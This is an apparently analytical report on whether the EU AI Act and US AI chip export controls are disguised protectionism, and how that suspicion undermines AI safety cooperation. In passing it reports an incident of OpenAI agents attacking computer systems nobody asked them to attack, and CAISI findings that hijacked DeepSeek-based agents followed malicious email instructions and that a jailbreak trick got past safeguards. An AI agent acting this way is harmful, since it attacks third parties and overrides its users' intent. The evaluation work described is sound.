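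With that caution, *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026) uses Epoch's data to count 12 developers whose models have probably passed the threshold. The table compares them with the leading models that American, European and Chinese developers produced in 2024, also using figures Nagrath cites.

| | American | European | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers probably above the threshold | 7 of 12 (58%) | 1 of 12 (8%) | 4 of 12 (33%) |
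| Leading models produced in 2024 | 40 of 57 (70%) | 3 of 57 (5%) | 14 of 57 (25%) |

The rows count different things, and one more European developer would double the European share in the first. But Americans make up a slightly smaller share of the developers above the threshold than of leading AI generally, and we would expect a larger share if the threshold had been designed to target them.

A panel would first ask whether the models on either side of the line are "like". Many of them compete for the same customers, so it would probably find that they are. It would then ask whether the extra obligations worsen conditions for imports. The case differs from *US–Clove Cigarettes*, where the exempt product was mostly American-made. Small models escape the extra obligations whether they are European or American, and Mistral's largest models, if they are above the line, face the same obligations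 as OpenAI's.

The timing of the threshold gives critics some reason to suspect that EU negotiators set it to exempt Mistral, Europe's best developer. When they agreed on it in December 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was probably already above it, while Mistral had not yet released a model anywhere near it. But Mistral Large came out in February 2024, so the threshold would have protected Mistral for only about two months.

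The governments with most to gain from such a plan also opposed the model rules. Sekine reports that France, Germany and Italy resisted strict duties because they feared harm to Europe's AI developers, and that the final duties were milder as a result. If those governments had expected the rules to hurt mainly American companies, they would have had less reason to weaken them. Soon after the agreement, President Macron complained that Europe was regulating things it would no longer produce.

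### Whether compute explains the difference

Finally, the panel would ask whether a difference in risk explains the difference in treatment. Compute is a useful first filter because developers know how much they have used before release, regulators can verify it from records, and models trained with more compute have generally been able to do more, including more dangerous things. Requiring every developer to run a full set of safety evaluations would most burden small developers, whose models are the least likely to need them.

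But the compute needed for a given capability is falling. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that improved methods reduce it about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that needed 10^25 operations in one year would need about 1.7 × 10^24 the next, and would fall below the threshold without becoming any safer. Kaplan's article likewise attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms.

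The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, uses 37 billion parameters at each step and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. It was more capable than Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, which is above the threshold. An American exporter could fairly ask why the weaker model should carry the heavier obligations. However, the company that benefits is Chinese, so the example is better evidence that the rule is imprecise than that it is protectionist.

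The Act lets regulators correct such mistakes. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, and the provider of a model above it can argue that the model does not pose one. The Commission can also change the threshold. These powers make the rule easier to defend, provided the Commission uses them in time, unlike in the palm oil case, where it reviewed its data too late.

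A threshold fixed at 10^25 operations will also cover more and more ordinary models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that 10 notable models would pass the higher threshold of 10^26 by 2026, and more than 200 by 2030. That may be too high, since Kaplan says that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26. The Act defines systemic risk relative to the most advanced models, and a model trained with 10^25 operations may no longer be one of them. More of the newly covered models will be European, which weakens the argument that the rule is discriminatory but strengthens the argument that it is excessive.

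A panel would probably accept compute as a legitimate basis for the distinction and focus on how the EU applies it. Mistakes that consistently favored European developers would suggest protectionism. For example, if the Commission designated efficient American or Chinese models below the compute threshold but not an equally capable Mistral model, safety would no longer explain the difference.

### The American case on costs

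Nagrath argues that American companies bear a disproportionate share of the Act's costs because they supply most of Europe's general-purpose models and many of its high-risk systems. Palantir, for instance, sells AI software to police in Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands. Chinese companies sell little in Europe, so they bear few of these costs, and Nagrath worries that they will spend the savings on catching up with the United States.

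Nagrath wrote the article for ITIF, the think tank that also criticised the DMA's thresholds, and ITIF classifies it under "Non-Tariff Attacks". ITIF's funders have included Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, which all sell AI in Europe. The figures may still be right, and some of them also support the case made by the Act's defenders.

The weak part of the argument is the claim that the burden on American companies is disproportionate. If they receive 95% of chatbot traffic, we should expect them to pay most of the cost of regulating chatbots. The small sellers in European AI are also mostly European, whereas those affected by the roof rule were foreign. Suppose the safety duties cost each developer €10 million a year. An American company with 100 million European users would pay €0.10 per user, while a European rival with 2 million users would pay €5. These fixed costs would protect the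 American company from European competition.

The complaint about fines is more persuasive. The maximum fines depend on a company's worldwide turnover, including business unrelated to AI. Microsoft's revenue was $281.7 billion in the 2025 financial year, so its maximum fine for a banned use would be 7% of that, or $19.7 billion. That is more than the roughly $13 billion a year it expected from its entire AI business. Such a limit could discourage a diversified company from offering a product with modest European sales.

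The EU bases fines on turnover because a fixed limit of €15 million would be only about half an hour's revenue for Microsoft. The €15 million limit still applies when it is higher than the turnover-based one, which can be harsher for small companies. A model developer with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to 15% of its turnover. The rule exposes large American companies to the largest fines in absolute terms, but a German conglomerate would face the same calculation. Regulators could not fine model providers until August 2026, so there is little evidence yet on whether they treat foreign ones more harshly.

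### Testing a product that keeps changing

고 examines conformity assessment, the part of the Act that most resembles traditional product regulation. Companies that make AI for products such as lifts, toys and medical devices add the Act's requirements to the safety assessment they already undergo. For most other high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, the provider checks its own compliance and signs a declaration, so a foreign company doesn't have to send anything to a European laboratory.

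Biometric systems, such as face recognition, are the main exception. A provider that has fully applied European standards may assess itself. Otherwise it must go to a notified body, an organisation that an EU country has designated to inspect products. So a foreign company that builds to a different standard faces an outside inspection that a company using European standards can avoid, even if their systems are equally safe. Under the Act, laboratories abroad can do the inspection only if their country has an agreement with the EU.

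Under the TBT Agreement, an assessment must be no stricter than necessary to give the importing country "adequate confidence" that a product complies. WTO tribunals have held that the permissible strictness depends on the danger, so a country can demand more tests for a high-voltage component than for a doll. 고 argues that this standard fits AI poorly because the agreement's drafters had in mind products that don't change after testing.

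A hiring system that learns from new applications might update itself every week. Requiring a new assessment for every update would mean 52 a year, and the cost could easily exceed what safety requires. Without any new assessments, the certificate would soon be out of date. The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification" but exempts changes that the provider planned and assessed in advance. 고 doubts that providers can predict how such a system will change. Regulators will have to decide how much unplanned change to tolerate, and an exporter may not know what they will accept until it has built the product.

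고 also questions the power of notified bodies to examine a trained model and its parameters. Many companies protect their models as trade secrets, and reading billions of numbers rarely explains a particular decision. A panel could therefore find the power stricter than necessary. But an inspector who has the model can run tests that its developer did not think of or did not want to run. The power would be easier to defend if inspectors used it only when ordinary testing left a specific doubt, and kept the model confidential.

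These problems would affect a German provider as much as an American one, so they are evidence that the rules are excessive, not discriminatory. The paper concludes that most of them come from applying a thirty-year-old agreement about physical goods to software, and would arise under any serious AI law.

### European standards and the charge of favouritism

The Act states its requirements in general terms, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Technical standards turn these requirements into instructions engineers can follow. The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards. If they fail, the Commission can write its own "common specifications".

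In 2023 ITIF's *Europe Goes Protectionist on Global Technical Standards* argued that the EU's process for setting AI standards "reek[s] of protectionism". A joint ISO and IEC committee had been working on AI standards for years, and ITIF thought the EU should use the results. It warned that the Commission could set an impossible deadline and then write the rules in private with participants it had picked.

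Some of the facts support ITIF. In 2022 the EU decided that only Europe's national standards bodies could cast the key votes on standards the Commission requests. The Commission also sent its main request on AI to CEN and CENELEC, leaving out ETSI, a standards body in which foreign companies have voting rights. ITIF was also right about the deadline, which CEN and CENELEC missed. The Act directs standard-setters to take account of international AI standards that are consistent with the EU's "values, fundamental rights and interests". A concern for rights is easy to defend, but "interests" could include commercial ones.

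ITIF was less convincing when it argued that values are not built into standards at all. A standard for testing a hiring system for bias has to specify which groups to compare and how large a difference between them is acceptable, and engineers can't settle those questions by measurement. 고 notes that countries will struggle to agree on standards for such risks. The Commission's research service has also given a technical reason for not simply adopting ISO's work: ISO's main standard on AI management deals largely with risks to the organisation that uses it, while the Act is about risks to the people affected.

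The final Act, which the EU adopted after ITIF wrote, lets the Commission write common specifications only if the standards bodies refuse the job, miss the deadline or produce something inadequate. Companies may also use a different method if they can show that it is at least as good. The Commission could still abuse this power, because it judges what is inadequate, but the power is no longer the open-ended one that ITIF described.

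The standards bodies' joint AI committee also adopts international standards from ISO and IEC where it considers them suitable, as da Fonseca Azevedo explains, and American companies can take part through their European subsidiaries. Trade unions have joined the effort too. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) is meant to help more groups take part in the drafting.

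If the EU ignored a suitable international standard, an exporting country could use the argument that won Peru the sardines case. The EU would then have to explain why the international standard would not protect people well enough. It could probably do so for a general management standard, but would find it much harder for a method of measuring accuracy, because the choice of method depends little on European values.

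### Digital sovereignty and buying European

EU leaders often say they want "digital sovereignty", meaning less dependence on foreign technology. The Commission's strategy for spreading AI, published in October 2025, encourages public bodies to buy European AI. In 2026 the EU was considering two broader proposals. The Industrial Accelerator Act would favour European-made products in some public purchasing. A revised Cybersecurity Act would let the EU designate countries as security concerns and restrict their suppliers.

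*China Raises Concerns Over EU Cybersecurity Act Revision and Industrial Accelerator Act* (Feng, 2026) reports that China complained to the WTO about both measures. According to Third World Network, China told the WTO's services council that the EU was using cybersecurity as a "pretext" and objected to restrictions based on "non-technical risks" in 18 sectors. The objection has some force, because a supplier cannot fix a non-technical risk by improving its product. But a government can reasonably worry that a foreign state could order that state's companies to spy or to switch off a service, and no laboratory test would rule that out.

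These plans show that the EU wants its own AI industry to grow at foreign companies' expense, which makes a protectionist motive for the AI Act more plausible. They are weaker evidence than they look, though, because the EU is pursuing this aim openly, and a government that can tell its ministries to buy European has less need to disguise protection as a safety test. The AI Act also burdens the European developers that the other policies are meant to help, and a subsidy would have built up a company like Mistral at less cost to everyone.

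The EU's trade agreements are a little more troubling. Sekine observes that the EU has kept detailed cooperation on AI out of them, while countries such as Singapore, Australia and the United Kingdom have begun to include it in theirs. A footnote in the EU's agreement with Japan instead confirms that either side may require certification or conformity assessment before AI goes on sale. The EU has a right to require them, but it could also have offered to accept Japanese tests, which a protectionist would avoid doing.

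The mixture of policies could also affect enforcement. European governments that invest in Mistral or depend on its models would lose money, or at least be embarrassed, if the Commission found one of those models unsafe. If this made the Commission more lenient towards Mistral than towards its foreign rivals, the safety rationale would be weaker, and outsiders would find the leniency hard to detect.

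### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the duties on high-risk systems (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, now have until 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The main duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Omnibus left them in place.

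American officials had been pressing for weaker rules. Vice-President JD Vance attacked excessive AI regulation in Paris in February 2025, and two months later the US mission to the EU objected to a draft code of practice for model providers. European companies were pressing too. In July 2025 more than 40 of them, including Airbus, Mistral and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, asked for a two-year pause. In September Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister who wrote an influential report on Europe's economy, called for a pause in the high-risk rules. The Commission publicly ruled out a delay in July but proposed one in November.

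The choice of what to delay suggests that European pressure mattered more than American pressure. The EU delayed the high-risk duties, which would have affected many European manufacturers, banks and employers, but kept the schedule for general-purpose models, which American companies dominate. European lobbying does not fully explain this choice, however, since the companies that wrote in July had also wanted a pause in the model rules.

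The late standards better explain the difference. Model providers had a finished code of practice to follow from July 2025, whereas providers of high-risk systems were still waiting for standards from CEN and CENELEC. Without those standards, companies would have faced large fines for breaking requirements that nobody had defined precisely. American pressure may have made the Commission more willing to act, but American companies did not get what they most wanted. Two months after the Omnibus took effect, Nagrath was still asking the EU to simplify its rules.

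## Chip controls, slowdown proposals and China's charge of containment

The AI Act limits what foreign companies may sell in Europe, while American export controls limit what American companies may sell to China. The United States says that the most advanced AI chips would strengthen China's armed forces, but China says the controls are really meant to contain its development. In September 2026 the argument spread to AI safety, when the head of a leading American AI company published an essay calling for both slower AI development and withholding chips from China. Although his safety proposals would have bound his own company first, Chinese commentators judged the whole plan by the chip proposals, which would have held back only China's developers.

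### What the chip controls restrict

Developers train advanced AI models on thousands of specialised chips, most of which Nvidia designs. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to export the most powerful of these chips, and equipment for making them, to China. It said China was using such technology to build weapons, speed up military planning and commit human rights abuses.

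Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had described a broader aim. He said that staying a couple of generations ahead in advanced chips was no longer enough, and that the United States must maintain "as large of a lead as possible". A control meant to preserve a lead succeeds only if the other country stays behind, whereas a safety rule for kettles can prevent burns without hurting any foreign manufacturer.

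The first rule covered chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling China the H800, a version of its H100 with slower connections. In October 2023 the department closed this gap with limits based mainly on raw computing power:

$$\text{total processing performance} = \text{trillions of operations per second} \times \text{bits per operation}$$

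The H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a performance score of about 15,800, more than three times the main limit of 4,800. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. It performs about 148 trillion, for a score of about 2,370. In April 2025 the United States required a licence for the H20 too, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips it could no longer sell.

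That loss shows why "protectionism" is an awkward word for these controls. An export ban doesn't shield any American firm from imports, and it takes a large market away from American chipmakers. It can still help American AI developers, because having fewer or worse chips raises their Chinese rivals' costs. The industry is divided accordingly. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, as being on opposite sides over China all year.

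The American government has also undermined its own security argument. In August 2025 Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China in return for export licences. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200 if the government received 25%. A payment to the US Treasury doesn't make a militarily useful chip less dangerous. Supporters argued that the sales would keep China dependent on American technology. But a government determined to contain China would not have offered the chips either, so these deals count against both the security explanation and the charge of containment.

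Another episode fits the security explanation better. On 12 June 2026 the U.S. government barred all foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's most powerful models, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company said it would have to switch the models off for every customer. The government lifted the restriction on 30 June. Officials who mainly wanted to help American AI companies would probably not have shut down one of those companies' best products.

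### The national-security exception

China complained to the WTO about the US chip controls on 12 December 2022. The GATT generally prohibits restrictions on exports as well as imports, so China would have had little trouble showing that the controls broke a rule. The United States replied that the controls concerned national security and that the WTO was the wrong place to discuss them. The case stalled at consultations.

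The American defence would be GATT Article XXI, which lets a government take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must relate to nuclear materials, relate to trade in arms or in other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military, or be taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

Unlike Article XX, Article XXI has no chapeau, so it does not expressly bar disguised restrictions on trade. A complainant also can't win by proposing a less restrictive alternative, such as inspecting Chinese data centres to see who uses the chips.

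The United States has long argued that the words "it considers" leave the whole decision to the government concerned. A WTO panel rejected that view in 2019, in a case about Russian limits on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia. The panel held that a tribunal can check whether a war or emergency really exists. But it left the response largely to the government, which need only act in good faith and choose measures that could plausibly protect its security. Russia won because its conflict with Ukraine was plainly an emergency.

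On 9 December 2022, three days before China filed the chip complaint, WTO panels ruled against American tariffs on steel and aluminium in cases brought by China and other members. They found that a worldwide glut of steel was not an emergency in international relations. The United States kept the tariffs and appealed the following month to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no members to hear the case.

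The chip controls have a better claim to the security exception than the steel tariffs did. An army can use the same chips as a hospital, and a company that sells them to a commercial data centre may indirectly supply the military. A panel would need evidence of how often this happens, and much of it is presumably secret. The United States could decline to provide it and argue that panels have no right to ask for it. If the panel then ruled for China, the United States could block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case, as it did with the steel tariffs.

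Article XXI would protect a sincere government from having to reveal its intelligence or trust a tribunal with its defence, but it would give nearly as much protection to a government that only wanted to hold back a competitor.

### The essay of 12 September

Chinese suspicion of Anthropic was already strong by September. In May the company had published a policy paper on competition with China. The Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily complained in *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) that the policy paper urged Washington to slow China's AI development instead of advocating dialogue. In July Anthropic again called for tighter export controls, as Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*. The company said Chinese rivals were closing the gap through unauthorised distillation, which means training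 one model on another's answers.

On 8 September three American security agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". China's commerce ministry replied the next day that distillation was a normal technique that American companies also used, including on Chinese models, and that the agencies were tying the interests of individual companies to national security (Xinhua, *商务部回应美发布中国人工智能企业对美蒸馏活动相关网络安全公告*, 2026). The ministry also called the accusation further evidence of American "technological hegemony" and of attempts to suppress competition (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026).

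Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) three days later, so the ministry's hegemony remark could not have been a response to it, although *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) presents it as one. The mistake is understandable because Amodei also called for a crackdown on distillation.

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, and this could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet. He proposed three steps:

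1. AI companies give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this at once, whatever its rivals did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

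Stan reports that Amodei also used the essay to ask Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to stop smuggling and remote access to data centres abroad. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his prediction that these measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

On 13 September the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called the essay "packed with containment provisions" and a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The same day, Beijing Daily said in *瞄准中国AI！美国"科技右翼"端出冷战剧本* (2026) that the proposal seemed to be about restraining excessive competition but had torn the disguise off some people in American technology. The foreign ministry's response on 14 September was milder.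 Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and that everyone should work together.

The Global Times widened the charge on 16 September, when Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, reported Chinese experts' view that the slowdown proposal and American officials' refusal of a moratorium both came from "protectionist instincts". But if protectionists are as likely to call for a slowdown as to oppose one, neither position is evidence of protectionism. Both camps did want to stay ahead of China, but they said so openly.

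### How a lead could buy time for safety

Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". The best argument for combining coordinated pacing with chip controls is that slowing down makes sense for a country only if rivals won't overtake it.

Suppose American developers are eight months ahead of Chinese ones and need ten extra months to make their next models safe. If Chinese developers don't slow down, the Americans finish two months behind. But if chip controls slow Chinese progress by a quarter over two years, Chinese developers lose six months, and the Americans can take the ten months and still finish four months ahead. On this view, chip controls let American developers do the safety work without losing their lead, so an American who cared only about safety might support both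 the controls and the delay.

The result depends on how well the controls work. If they slow China by only 5%, it loses just over a month, and the Americans still finish slightly behind. China could also respond by making more of its own chips or by skipping safety tests to catch up. If it skipped the tests, American models would become safer and Chinese ones more dangerous.

The argument also depends on a Chinese lead being dangerous. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities China would lead in, and how a small advantage in a model would turn into military domination. He also asks how China would react to the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. If China raced harder in response, that could cancel out the extra time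 the controls were meant to provide.

Finally, a company with a lead doesn't have to use the extra time for safety. It could use all ten months to win customers. Amodei's answer is that embedded evaluators could report whether Anthropic was keeping its promises. This would make the promises more credible to Americans, but Chinese officials would have to trust evaluators whom an American company had let in.

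### Why the plan looked self-serving

A Chinese critic could accept every danger Amodei describes and still object to his plan. The incident that alarmed him involved American agents, and a shortage of chips in China would not have prevented it. A Chinese developer that let in evaluators, tested every model and slowed down as much as Anthropic would still be unable to buy the chips. The first American shrimp ban had the same defect, since it excluded shrimp because of their country of origin even when the boats had used the right nets.

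Amodei could reply that he fears what the Chinese state would do with powerful AI, and that no precaution by a Chinese developer would remove that danger. This reply is coherent, and the American rule on sales of personal data names specific countries for a similar reason. But the chip controls then rest on a judgement about China's government, and evidence that AI systems can escape control doesn't support that judgement.

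The suspicion was stronger because the proposal came from Amodei, who runs Anthropic. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told the Global Times that Chinese open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, are challenging Anthropic's closed models on cost and performance. She thought Amodei wanted restrictions to protect his company's advantage. Liu Shaoshan, a Shenzhen researcher who once worked with Amodei, added that describing AI as decisive for national security turns an AI company into "strategic infrastructure" and raises its value.

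American critics made similar points. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed rules for that race. Leavy (2026) made the opposite accusation in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

Like a carmaker's support for the roof rule, Anthropic's commercial interest is weak evidence of motive. The distribution of burdens is more informative:

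| Proposal | American AI developers | Chinese AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic accepts them now and wants governments to require them of its rivals | No duty unless China agrees to one |
| Limits on the pace of development | Companies in democratic countries accept them first | No limit unless governments reach an agreement |
| No sales of advanced chips or chipmaking equipment | Keep their access to chips | Lose access, whatever their safety record |
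| Crackdown on distillation | Gain protection from imitation | Lose a cheap way to improve their models |

The safety proposals in the first two rows burden American companies before anyone else, so Amodei did not ask only others to slow down. The trade measures in the last two rows burden only Chinese developers. The burdens that Anthropic accepted are evidence that its safety proposals were sincere, but they are weak evidence of why it wanted the chip controls.

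Putting all four in one essay encouraged readers to assign them a single motive. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, called it contradictory to seek China's cooperation while trying to slow it down. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, an American institute, raised the problem with the Associated Press. If the United States wants China to cooperate on safety while restricting its computing power, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" Separate essays would not have prevented this, since journalists at Chinese newspapers had read the May paper too.

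### The November essay and the Hong Kong panel

Amodei kept this combination in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), summarising his third step as coordinating with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) dates Part 2 to 30 November, when the Democrats were preparing to take control of Congress. Amodei called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because, he argued, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also welcomed the hotline for reporting AI incidents that the US and Chinese governments had announced after their leaders met in September.

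Most of the essay was about American law. Amodei proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and government power to hold back dangerous development. He also wanted a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor. All of this would bind Anthropic, but David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Sacks was not defending Chinese industry, so the suspicion can't come only from hostility to America.

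*Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarises how senior Chinese advisers responded at a forum in Hong Kong in early December. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount" and that regulators shouldn't curb progress over any single worry. Gong Ke, who heads a state-backed AI strategy institute, said that evidence and market forces, not powerful figures with vested interests, should set the pace.

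Neither Gao nor Gong dismissed the danger. Gao would restrict systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong wanted compulsory incident reporting and pointed to civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the session, warned that developers may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it, which is close to Amodei's reason for wanting more time.

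By then Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had both said that their companies had slowed internal development, and Altman said this had put his company at a real competitive disadvantage. In September Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst, had predicted that no company would slow down, because they "all want others to slow down while they keep running". The executives' statements, if true, prove him wrong, but nobody in Beijing could measure the slowdown, so it was a weaker signal there than the competitive disadvantage would suggest.

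### Whether Beijing would have refused any slowdown

China might have rejected a slowdown even if Amodei had never mentioned chips, because a country that is behind usually has more to lose from one. Suppose China is eight months behind and both countries agree to halve their speed. China would then need 16 months to reach the current American level, so an agreement that applies equally to both countries would double the American lead.

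Some evidence supports this explanation. In March 2023 an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute, an American charity, asked all AI developers to pause work on the most powerful systems for six months. It didn't ask for chip controls or single out China, and the Chinese government didn't take it up. But the American government didn't either, and AI was much weaker then. Gao's statement in Hong Kong is more direct evidence, because his reason for rejecting a slowdown would apply no matter who proposed it.

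The advisers' other remarks suggest that Chinese resistance depends on the type of measure. They accepted incident reporting and limits on particular dangerous systems, which would burden China's industry much less than a general limit on the speed of AI development. Beijing had also agreed to talks with Washington on AI risks, despite the chip controls.

Both explanations can be partly right. Suppose, for illustration, that China would reject 95% of slowdown proposals that came with chip controls and 85% of those that didn't. Dropping the controls would triple the chance of acceptance, from 5% to 15%, but China would still probably refuse. Nobody has tested this, because no American government has made either offer. The chip proposals did give Chinese commentators an easy subject, and the Global Times could discuss containment at length without taking a position on whether a swarm of AI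 agents might take over the internet.

### The same charge against China

China has also used security arguments that help its own firms. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia said it would resume H20 sales, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain whether the chips had "backdoors" that would let outsiders track or disable them. Nvidia denied that they did. According to press reports, Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20, which left more of the market to domestic chipmakers such as Huawei.

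The worry had a real basis, because members of the US Congress had proposed making exported AI chips report their location. But that proposal concerned future chips, and the regulator published no evidence that the H20 could do this. Having Chinese engineers test the chip would have been a less restrictive way to find out. The episode also complicates the charge of containment, since China was turning away a chip that the United States had just agreed to sell. According to Lee, each country wants to avoid depending on technology that the other controls.

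On 16 October 2026 China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that one stated aim was to prevent misuse, and that the commerce ministry promised to leave most AI technology freely exportable. Five weeks earlier, the ministry had accused the United States of turning AI resources that should be open to all into the property of a few companies.

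The Chinese draft is in some ways milder than the American measures. It exempts technology that is already public and would still let foreigners use Chinese models through websites and apps, whereas the American order in June cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models completely. But the draft would restrict companies' deployment of the listed models abroad. An Indian or Brazilian company that wanted to run one on its own computers couldn't easily tell whether Beijing was worried about misuse or competitors.

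## How the charge weakens joint work on AI safety

Governments that suspect commercial motives behind each other's AI rules may also distrust each other's test results, hold back safety promises to use in trade talks, or refuse to join a common body. There is good evidence that trade and AI safety have become mixed up in these ways since 2025. It is much harder to show that the suspicion prevented cooperation, because the United States and China had other reasons not to cooperate.

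### Warnings from a rival

Suppose an American institute reports that a Chinese AI model is dangerous, and a Brazilian official has to decide whether hospitals should stop using it. The official initially puts the chance that the model is dangerous at 20%. A neutral laboratory would flag 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, so its warning would raise the estimate to 69%. But the official suspects that the American institute would flag 95% of dangerous Chinese models and 70% of safe ones. Its warning therefore raises the estimate only to 25%, and the hospitals may keep using the model. This can happen even if the institute is completely honest, because the estimate depends on how far the official trusts it.

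The closest real case is the evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, that the US government's AI testing institute published on 30 September 2025. The institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. It used 19 benchmarks, or standard tests, some of them public and some private. The main findings were:

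- **Hijacking.** An AI agent can come across malicious instructions while working, for example in an email. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as the leading American models. In a simulation, hijacked agents ran malware and stole passwords.
- **Jailbreaking.** When testers used a common trick for getting around a model's safeguards, that DeepSeek model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests. The American models answered 8%.
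- **Politics.** DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones.
- **Performance and cost.** The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. One American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance.

The first two findings are safety warnings, while the last is mostly advice on which product to buy. CAISI published them together, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick summed them up by saying "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Foreign readers therefore received the safety warnings from a department that was also promoting American AI.

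Eric Hartford, an American developer of open AI models, accused NIST of presenting a political attack as science. He objected that NIST had found no backdoor or spyware, and that it confused the risk of sending data to DeepSeek's servers with that of running a downloaded model on one's own computer. That distinction is important, but neither objection rebuts the finding on hijacking, since a model can obey a malicious instruction without containing hidden code. The political test is easier to criticise because it checks for Beijing's claims and so can't show whether American models repeat Washington's.

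Readers who distrust CAISI can check some of its findings independently. DeepSeek itself had warned that month in a *Nature* paper that open models like its own were susceptible to jailbreaking. Anyone can also download the models and rerun the public tests.

The private tests are a harder problem. In a later evaluation of DeepSeek V4, NIST reported these scores, among others:

| Test | OpenAI GPT-5.5 | Anthropic Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
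|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (coding, public) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (coding, private) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics, public) | 100% | 92% | 97% |

DeepSeek was 5 points behind Anthropic's model on the public coding test but 16 points behind on PortBench, a private test that CAISI built. The private test may well be more accurate, because a developer can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident. But a Chinese official may suspect that CAISI chose questions that favor American models, and can't check because the questions are secret.

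CAISI also called V4 the most capable Chinese model to date in the areas it tested, and the table shows V4 beating Anthropic's model in mathematics. An institute that only wanted to promote American products would have preferred to leave out both findings. But American officials can cite Chinese progress to argue for tighter chip controls, so even CAISI's praise is open to some suspicion.

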